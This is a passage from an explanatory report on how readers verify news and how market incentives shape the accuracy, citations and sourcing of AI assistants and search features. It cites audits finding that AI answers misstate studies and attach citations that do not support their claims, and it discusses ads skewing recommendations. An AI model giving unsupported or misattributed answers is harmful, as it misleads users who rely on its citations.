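| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a label, people were about as likely to suspect the real photograph as the AI image. They had to answer yes or no, so the 47% who suspected the photograph probably included many who were guessing rather than convinced it was fake. The agency's credit should have settled the question, but it reduced suspicion by only about four points.

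Neither the AI image nor the labels measurably changed average demand for the newsletter. But demand was about 10 points higher with the AI image than with the photograph among people who misjudged the picture's origin, and about 10 points lower among those who judged it correctly.

People who believed the picture was AI-generated were less likely to want the newsletter than people who believed it was a real photograph, whichever picture they had actually seen. The greater interest among people who mistook the AI image for a photograph therefore doesn't show that AI images themselves attract readers.

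People who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures, so suspicion may not have caused the lower demand. To test whether it did, Adena and colleagues used the labels, which they had assigned at random. When the AI label convinced people that an image was generated, they rated the outlet's quality lower, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether suspicion reduced it. The study also used only one article and one pair of pictures.

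A newspaper may keep out most fakes and still lose some of the benefit of doing so, because readers suspect its real photographs too.

### More worry, less direct reading

Growing concern about fake news has not led more people to visit news organisations' own sites. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 62% of people were concerned about telling real news from fake online, up four points in a year. The share who used news organisations' own sites and apps had fallen by 12 points since 2020, to 51%, putting them behind social media and video networks, at 54%, for the first time.

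Trust in news also fell, from 40% to 37%, the lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015. But trust in the most widely used news brands held up better. Only 22% of people trust news on social media, and a similar share trust news from chatbots. Because people now get more of their news on such platforms, overall trust can fall without any newspaper becoming less trusted.

The fall in direct use fits less well with the prediction that people will turn to familiar names. One explanation, from foraging theory, is that time matters more to people than doubts about accuracy. Someone already scrolling through a feed reaches the next news story in a second, but has to decide separately to visit a newspaper's site. The Reuters Institute similarly concludes that convenience seems to outweigh concern.

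Platforms also account for part of the shift. Meta said in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and AI summaries have reduced clicks to publishers. Some of the news people see on social media comes from newspapers, so they can rely on familiar outlets without visiting them.

Records of what people see on their phones suggest the gap is much wider than the survey implies. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Aridor and colleagues of smartphone use during the 2024 US election. News apps accounted for less than 1% of people's exposure to news content, though this figure may leave out newspapers read in a browser. Social media accounted for more than 30 times as much as news apps. The median participant saw election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day, which leaves little time to choose carefully among outlets.

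The German experiment and the survey can both be right, because they describe different people. "News lovers" fell from 29% of the Reuters Institute's respondents in 2021 to 22%, but they still read and pay for news about as much as before. If fakes make such readers slightly more loyal to a newspaper, the effect could matter a great deal to that newspaper but barely show up in the habits of the whole population.

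### Where people say they check a doubtful claim

People may still go to familiar sources when they doubt something in particular. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) lists where people said they would check online news they suspected was false.

| Where people would check | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A news outlet they trust | 38% |
| An official source, such as a government website | 35% |
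| A search engine | 33% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% |
| Social media | 14% |

The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that 43% of respondents would rely on news publishers, including those who would look for traditional news outlets through search engines or social media. People who chose search engines or social media most often said they would look there for official sources. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

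Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a co-author of the 2025 report, explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* that people under 35 were about as likely as older people to name a trusted news outlet. Yet most 18- to 24-year-olds in the 2026 survey got their news mainly from social media, video networks and chatbots. This fits the prediction that the same person will be choosier for some questions than for others. Someone who doesn't go to a newspaper every morning may still go to one when an answer matters.

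But people trust different outlets. In Britain and Denmark, many people named the public broadcaster. In the United States, the most common answers were CNN and Fox News, which appeal to opposite sides in politics. Two Americans who each check a claim with an outlet they trust may therefore get different answers.

People with less education were less likely to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers, and more likely not to know where to go. NE Times reports that in Australia, 50% of people who had received news literacy education said they would check with a trusted news outlet, compared with 36% of those who hadn't. The difference doesn't show how well such courses work, since people who take them may already be more interested in news or better educated.

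Use of official sources also varies. In the Philippines, 40% named government websites and 37% named news outlets, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *More Filipinos now worried about fake news online than ever before*. Across all the countries surveyed, people on the political right were less likely than others to name official sources.

All these figures describe what people think they would do after deciding to check. People may rarely decide to check, as was true of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey. Counts of visits to official sites would be better evidence, especially if they showed what people had been reading just before.

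### Reading laterally

When people do check an unfamiliar website, many look more closely at the site itself, but professional fact-checkers quickly leave it to find out what others say about the people behind it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) named this habit after the row of new tabs that fact-checkers open across the browser. They watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud.

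In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes a leading medical journal. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but half of the historians wouldn't choose between them and 60% of the students chose the College.

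One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for its name and learned from Wikipedia about the split. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the article's references, and most of those seven took them as a sign that the article could be trusted. Students liked the layout and the official-looking logo. An organisation can easily choose a respectable name, design a logo and add references, but it has much less control over what others write about it.

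In another task, participants examined a page on minimumwage.com that argued against raising wages. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation. Both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants had five minutes, and those who hadn't found the institute by then got a hint and three more minutes.

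| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the institute | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find the firm, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Fact-checkers also chose more carefully which search results to open. One skipped the first four results and picked the fifth, from a site that tracks front groups. Digital Promise, an education organisation, advises teachers to encourage this "click restraint". The students in Joachims and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, tended to click the top result even when the second looked better.

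The study was small, and the fact-checkers do this work for a living. The scoring also favoured them because it rewarded finding out who was behind a site, which is the purpose of lateral reading. Still, the gaps were large, and the historians were experts at judging documents, so general critical reading skill was evidently not enough.

Lateral reading works only if a search turns up independent pages. One historian typed the wage site's name with a space in the wrong place and got a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. An organisation could now use AI to publish flattering descriptions of itself on many sites, and even skilled searchers would then miss independent pages more often. Wineburg and McGrew did their study five years before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how well fact-checkers would handle such results.

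### What it costs to reach a primary source

Readers can't tell whether a claim is true just from knowing who runs the site, because lobbying groups and respected newspapers can both publish correct or incorrect figures. To check the claim, they have to trace it to its primary source. News articles are often little help with this. Capozza and colleagues cite a finding that less than a third of what French online news media published in 2013 was original reporting, so a reader who opens a second article to confirm the first may be reading the same report again.

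The aspirin patient would need more time and knowledge for each step towards the origin of a claim. Suppose a newspaper's health page says to wait 30 minutes between the two drugs. To verify this, the patient has to go beyond the FDA's page for the public, find the technical document that gives the interval, and check whether it covers the kind of aspirin they take. The FDA is the primary source for its own advice, but the evidence about how the drugs interact comes from studies that few patients could evaluate.

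The times in Wineburg and McGrew's wage task give a rough idea of when such a search is worthwhile. Suppose one claim in ten is wrong, and finding out who is behind a site always exposes the error. A fact-checker who needs about 3.4 minutes should check whenever a mistake would waste more than 34 minutes. If the students who failed used their full eight minutes, the average student spent about 7.6 minutes and had a 40% chance of success. For them, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than about three hours. Lay readers may therefore be right to check seldom, given how poor they are at it.

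The time these checks take also helps explain why a familiar source is valuable. A reader who spends seven minutes finding out who runs a health site, and then uses it 100 times, has spent about four seconds on checking per visit. Checking a new site every time would take nearly 12 hours. Official addresses can save even the first seven minutes, and generated text is rare on .gov and .edu sites. But readers have to know which endings mean something. One of the Stanford students thought .org might mean a site had a government subsidy, although almost anyone can register a .org address.

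A source can also become unreliable after a reader has stopped checking it, and the reader may go on trusting it for years. A newspaper may get a new owner or dismiss the people who verify its pictures, and a government may begin to publish misleading figures. The Reuters Institute warns that official sources sometimes spread misinformation themselves.

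## What these habits reward in the deployment of AI

If users can't tell an AI assistant's accurate answers from its wrong ones, a company that spends nothing on accuracy can charge the same price as a rival that invests in it and keep the money it saves. The economist George Akerlof described a version of this problem in a 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. Sellers know whether their car is bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale.

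Suppose people would pay $20 a month for an accurate assistant and $15 for a careless one. Running either costs $10 a month per user, and checking answers properly adds $3. If users can tell the two apart, the accurate company earns $7 per user and the careless one earns $5, so accuracy is more profitable. If users know only that one of the two companies is careless, they will pay $17.50 for either. The accurate company then earns $4.50 and the careless one $7.50, so the accurate company has a reason to stop checking. Once users realise it has stopped, the price falls to $15 and both earn $5.

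Akerlof's car buyers learn the quality of a car by driving it, but the aspirin patient may never learn whether the advice was right. Economists call such advice a credence good, meaning that its quality stays hidden even after use. Users in the example know how good assistants are on average, but people who overestimated that average would keep paying the higher price after both companies had stopped checking.

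### What makes accuracy pay

Accuracy pays if mistakes cost the company enough. Suppose that spending an extra c dollars on each answer lowers the share of wrong answers by e. If a fraction d of mistakes each make a user leave, and a user who leaves would have brought in V dollars, the spending is worthwhile when

e × d × V > c

If extra checking costs one cent per answer and prevents five mistakes in every 100 answers, preventing each mistake costs 20 cents. For a free user worth $6 in future advertising, the checking pays for itself only if at least one in 30 of those mistakes would have driven the user away. For a professional worth $600 in future subscriptions, the threshold is one in 3,000. Professionals may also notice more mistakes, at least in work like programming, where bad code often fails to run. Companies therefore have more reason to be accurate for programmers than for patients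 using a free service, although a mistake could do a patient more harm.

Legal liability would add a cost even when no user leaves. Audits and reputation help by letting one person's discovery reach everyone else. But some mistakes damage a reputation more than others. Aral and colleagues recall that Google's AI search advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, which became famous because anyone could see it was absurd. They also describe an answer that claimed a study had found higher risks of infection and bleeding in women who had abortions. The study had found those risks in women who decided against an abortion, but a reader had to open it to notice the error.

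Aral and colleagues want governments to require audited reports from the largest companies, including the rate of unsupported claims and the number of complaints on each topic. Such reports would help users compare the accuracy of assistants before choosing one.

### Citations, doubt and accuracy

In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust even when one of them was bad, and marking doubtful passages lowered it. A company that wants users to trust its answers can therefore gain by showing links, but gains little more by making sure the linked pages support the text. According to Aral and colleagues, links raised trust most among people with less education and people who worked outside technology. If these users are also less likely to catch a bad citation, companies gain even less from providing correct ones.

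However, Google doesn't always include citations. In the searches that Aral and colleagues ran, its generated answers included references only 50% of the time on Covid, compared with 92% on other subjects. If Google used citations only to win trust, it probably wouldn't leave them out of so many answers about a disease. The cause could be technical, or it could be a choice that Google hasn't explained.

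Google's public case for these features rests on use and satisfaction. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a June 2026 company blog post, reports that AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and that people are more satisfied with Search and search more often. The post gives no error rate, though Google probably measures accuracy internally. But Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no measurable gain in satisfaction and no clear change in the number of searches, so even the published measures are open to question.

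Some evidence suggests that companies compete on accuracy. OpenAI built HealthBench, the medical test that Agnoli and colleagues later used to mark Google's answers. When a company publishes a test like this, outsiders can use it to compare rival products. But few ordinary users see these comparisons, and competition hasn't made citations dependable. In a 2025 audit that Aral and colleagues cite, about 30% of the medical claims made by one of the best systems lacked support in its sources. In Google's health Overviews of September 2026, about 43% of statements with citations lacked such support. The audits tested different products, so they can't show that citations got worse, but neither suggests that the problem has gone away.

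Competition may discourage a company from admitting doubt. If one assistant marks its doubtful claims and an equally unreliable rival doesn't, users will tend to trust the rival more. Aral and colleagues recommend that companies highlight how certain an answer is and flag claims on which good sources disagree. A company would lose less by doing this if its rivals had to do it too.

They also propose claim-level citations, which would link every substantial claim to the passage that supports it. When one answer in ten is wrong, a two-minute check is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes. If a link cut the check to 15 seconds, it would be worthwhile for any mistake that would waste more than two and a half minutes. Companies would also have more reason to cite correctly, because users would catch more bad citations. Checking the links would not catch every error, though,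 because a passage can support a false claim. The proposal also remains voluntary. The British rules described below require clear and accurate attribution, but not a link from each claim to a passage.

### A supply of sources that nobody owns

When an assistant answers a question in full, its user doesn't need to click through, and the page that supplied the answer loses a visit. Suppose five assistants draw on the same site for some subject, and each can earn an extra $10 a month by answering in full instead of sending readers to the site. Each time one of them starts doing this, the site loses income and cuts back its coverage, which costs the five assistants $30 a month in total, or $6 each. The assistant that made the change still comes out $4 ahead, so each of the five has a reason to make it. If they all do, each earns an extra $10 but loses $6 for each of the five changes, which leaves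 it $20 a month worse off than if none had.

A single assistant without rivals would bear the whole $30 and would send readers on. Google is the closest to that position, with about 88% of referral traffic, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare. Cloudflare carries traffic for over 20% of the web and sells tools for controlling the crawlers that copy web pages for search engines and AI companies. With that share of referrals, Google has more to lose than a small chatbot company if websites stop publishing. But it also has to keep its users from moving to chatbots, and readers' and publishers' losses don't appear in its accounts.

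Websites are getting fewer visitors in return for the content that crawlers take. Weiss and colleagues report that AI training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Training crawlers send sites no visitors. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that the publisher People Inc. lost a total of 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026. Changes to Google's ranking may explain part of that loss.

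When sites lose visits, the supply of new writing doesn't necessarily shrink right away. Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions, but Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no drop in news publishers' advertisements for editorial jobs after ChatGPT's release. Editorial work even made up a growing share of their vacancies. Instead of mass-producing text, publishers added features that a chatbot can't easily reproduce, and the number of interactive elements on their pages rose by 68% relative to retail sites. Advertising and tracking components, which are less welcome to readers, rose by 50%. These are short-run results, and a newsroom can shrink without changing its vacancies if it doesn't replace people who leave.

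### What blocking cost the newspapers

A publisher that objects to AI companies using its work can ask their crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Zhao and Berman studied 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which did this at some point, mostly in the second half of 2023. Because the sites acted at different times, they could use difference-in-differences to compare sites that had just blocked a crawler with those that hadn't yet or never did. They ended their analysis at May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, to keep that change from affecting the results.

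In the six weeks after blocking, visits fell by about 7% compared with not blocking.

| Source of data on visits | Estimated change in weekly visits | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

A site that blocks crawlers will get fewer automated visits by definition. Comscore's figures are the least affected by this because they come from the browsing of American households, but they are also the least certain. The loss seems to be limited to large publishers. In a wider sample, visits to the 50 biggest news sites fell by about 7%, while the estimate for those ranked 101 to 500 was slightly positive but not clearly different from zero. Even among the large newspapers, the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

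Zhao and Berman think the most likely cause is that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This doesn't easily explain a loss in the first six weeks, because blocking a crawler doesn't remove a newspaper from a model that has already learned from it. Chance or some unnoticed difference between the sites could also have contributed. Only six newspapers never blocked a crawler, so there were fewer sites to compare against as more of the others did. But visits were not already falling before the block, and 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in the file around that time.

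If the loss was real, a publisher that withdraws alone suffers that loss while its rivals take its place in the answers. Some of the newspapers removed their blocks in 2024. Many publishers withdrawing together would put more pressure on AI companies, but each would then gain by staying while the others left.

### The right to opt out

Blocking Google was riskier still, because the same crawler supplies both its AI features and ordinary search. Britain was the first country to act on this. On 3 June 2026, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features without leaving search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers training a model, fine-tuning it (further training for a particular purpose) and "grounding" (drawing on a page to write a particular answer). Google may not lower a site's ordinary search ranking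 for opting out. It must also attribute content clearly and give publishers figures on how users engage with their pages in AI features.

Google has nine months, until March 2027, to comply in full. It had argued in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) that some of the regulator's draft rules would disproportionately affect users and publishers. But on the day of the order, Google began testing an opt-out switch with some British site owners and promised to offer it worldwide later. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* describes the switch as still limited to selected owners. According to PPC Land, Google told the regulator that it could not remove content already in its models, so the switch won't undo past use of that content.

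An opt-out changes Google's incentives only if enough publishers might use it. If a single newspaper leaves, Google can still write the AI Overview from other newspapers' pages, so the newspaper gives up its citation and still loses readers to the summary. That citation may bring in few readers anyway, since links inside Overviews attracted only about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Publishers can't easily check this for their own sites. According to Digiday, Google shows them how often their pages appear in AI answers but, as of June 2026, not how often anyone clicked. Some of the people Digiday interviewed expected hardly any publishers to opt out, though sites that depend on subscriptions risk less by trying it than sites that depend on advertising. Stuart Forrest, a former audience director at the publisher Bauer, feared that Google would present low use of the opt-out as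 proof that publishers were content.

The order also lacks the separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode that publishers have asked for, and it includes no way of making Google pay, as the law firm Steptoe points out. Competition researchers quoted in the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”* doubted that an opt-out would work and suggested that Google might have to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The regulator has delayed its work on fair payment terms by 12 months. Impress and the Independent Media Association called the delay dangerous, but the regulator says it could bring forward measures on a "fair exchange of value".

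The European Commission's investigation of Google, which began in December 2025, is still open and could lead to binding changes or to fines of up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's AI opt-out and what would persuade them to, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. Five French publishing groups filed a complaint at the end of October, three months after AI Overviews reached France. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups' public statement contains no traffic figures.

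About 17% of the sites that use Cloudflare refuse AI training, but fewer than 1% refuse search, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. Cloudflare had planned to block Google's crawler on sites that refuse training, which could have removed them from search results. It dropped the plan in September 2026 and now adds the refusal to each site's robots.txt as a rule, and Microsoft's Bing plans to follow that rule from early 2027. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. It lets a site refuse training with little risk to its visits from search, but it doesn't address the visits the site loses to generated answers.

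### Paying for content

Licensing gives publishers a reason to keep producing material even if fewer people visit. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Even Cloudflare, which wants this market to grow, thinks these agreements are unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. Agarwal and Sen add that a licence fee doesn't bring a publisher new subscribers or a direct relationship with readers, and that large publishers can negotiate terms that small ones can't. Weak bargaining power is a particular problem for the small specialist sites that already lose the most visits to chatbots.

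A flat fee also does little to encourage accuracy, because the AI company pays the same whether it quotes an article correctly or garbles it. Once it has paid, it pays nothing extra when its answer replaces a reader's visit to the article.

In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced Pay Per Crawl, which let sites charge AI companies each time a crawler fetched a page. The charge gives those companies a reason to stop wasting sites' resources. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the visits from well-behaved crawlers are to pages that haven't changed. But the charge could also discourage companies from checking whether a page has changed, and their assistants' answers might then go out of date. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that the number of crawls is also a poor measure of a page's value, because an assistant may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers.

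In July 2026 Cloudflare therefore began turning the scheme into Pay Per Use, under which a site earns money when an answer or search result draws on its content. Its first partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com, are far smaller than Google or OpenAI, and Conroy calls the scheme an experiment. It would reward sources for being useful to assistants, which is closer to what publishers want, but it would also reward anyone who can get cited, accurate or not. If each use earned a tenth of a cent, an investigation that cost $500 would need 500,000 uses to pay for itself, while a generated page that cost five cents would need 50. Unless assistants choose their sources well, most of the profit could go to the sites that produce the most pages for the least money.

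### Influence over the answer

A company gains more when an assistant recommends only its product than when its product is one of ten links. Companies can try to get that recommendation by paying the assistant's provider or by writing pages that the assistant will cite.

Google's advertising business gives it little reason to avoid answers that replace visits to other sites. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced unpaid clicks but did not change the number of clicks on sponsored links, so publishers lost traffic while Google's advertising seems to have been unharmed.

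Advertising inside a conversation also tempts the assistant's owner to skew recommendations. Suppose two hotels look equally good to a traveller, but one pays the owner $20 for each booking. The owner earns more if the assistant recommends that hotel, and the traveller will never know what the other would have been like. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. The promise matters commercially because users who suspect a paid answer may leave. But nobody can verify it from a single conversation. An outside auditor would have to ask the same questions many times, with and without advertisers present, and compare the recommendations.

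Writing for assistants extends search engine optimisation, the practice of adapting pages so that they rank well. Through Cloudflare's scheme with Ceramic, site owners will learn which queries led to their pages, which snippet appeared and how high it ranked. Google's advice on appearing in its AI features includes offering readers something unique and organising pages well. A hospital could use such information to make its advice easier for an assistant to find and quote correctly, but a supplement company could also use it to choose which health questions to answer with promotion of its products.

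Whether this helps or harms readers depends on how assistants choose pages. Companies have a reason to publish accurate claims if assistants favour pages that independent sources confirm, but they can more easily supply clear, confident wording on the exact question if assistants favour that instead.

### Cheap pages and honest labels

Generated pages are an extreme case of the lemons problem, because they cost almost nothing to produce and readers can barely tell how they were made. If each visit brings in one cent of advertising revenue, a freelance article that costs $30 needs 3,000 visits to break even, while a generated page that costs five cents needs five. A publisher can make money even if most of its generated pages fail, as long as a few rank well, which helps explain why generated text has spread so widely on sites that hardly anyone links to.

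Google's penalties also deter spam less when pages are cheap to produce. Its spam policy forbids producing pages in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them, which sensibly leaves room for generated pages that help readers. But the owner of a demoted site can start another for very little, whereas a content farm that had paid freelancers for thousands of articles had more to lose. Bevendorff and colleagues found that commercial spam crept back between Google's updates.

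Publishers who admit to using AI can expect a small penalty and no obvious reward. In Li and Aral's experiment, an AI label made people somewhat less willing to share an answer. In the Warwick study, a label lowered a news site's quality rating among readers who believed it. Publishers who say nothing usually avoid this penalty, so readers can learn very little from a missing label. The publishers most likely to label their content are those honest enough to accept the penalty.

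A platform can remove that choice by detecting generated content itself, as Deezer does with music. But if a search engine demoted all the generated text it detected, a careful publisher who used AI would have a reason to disguise its text.
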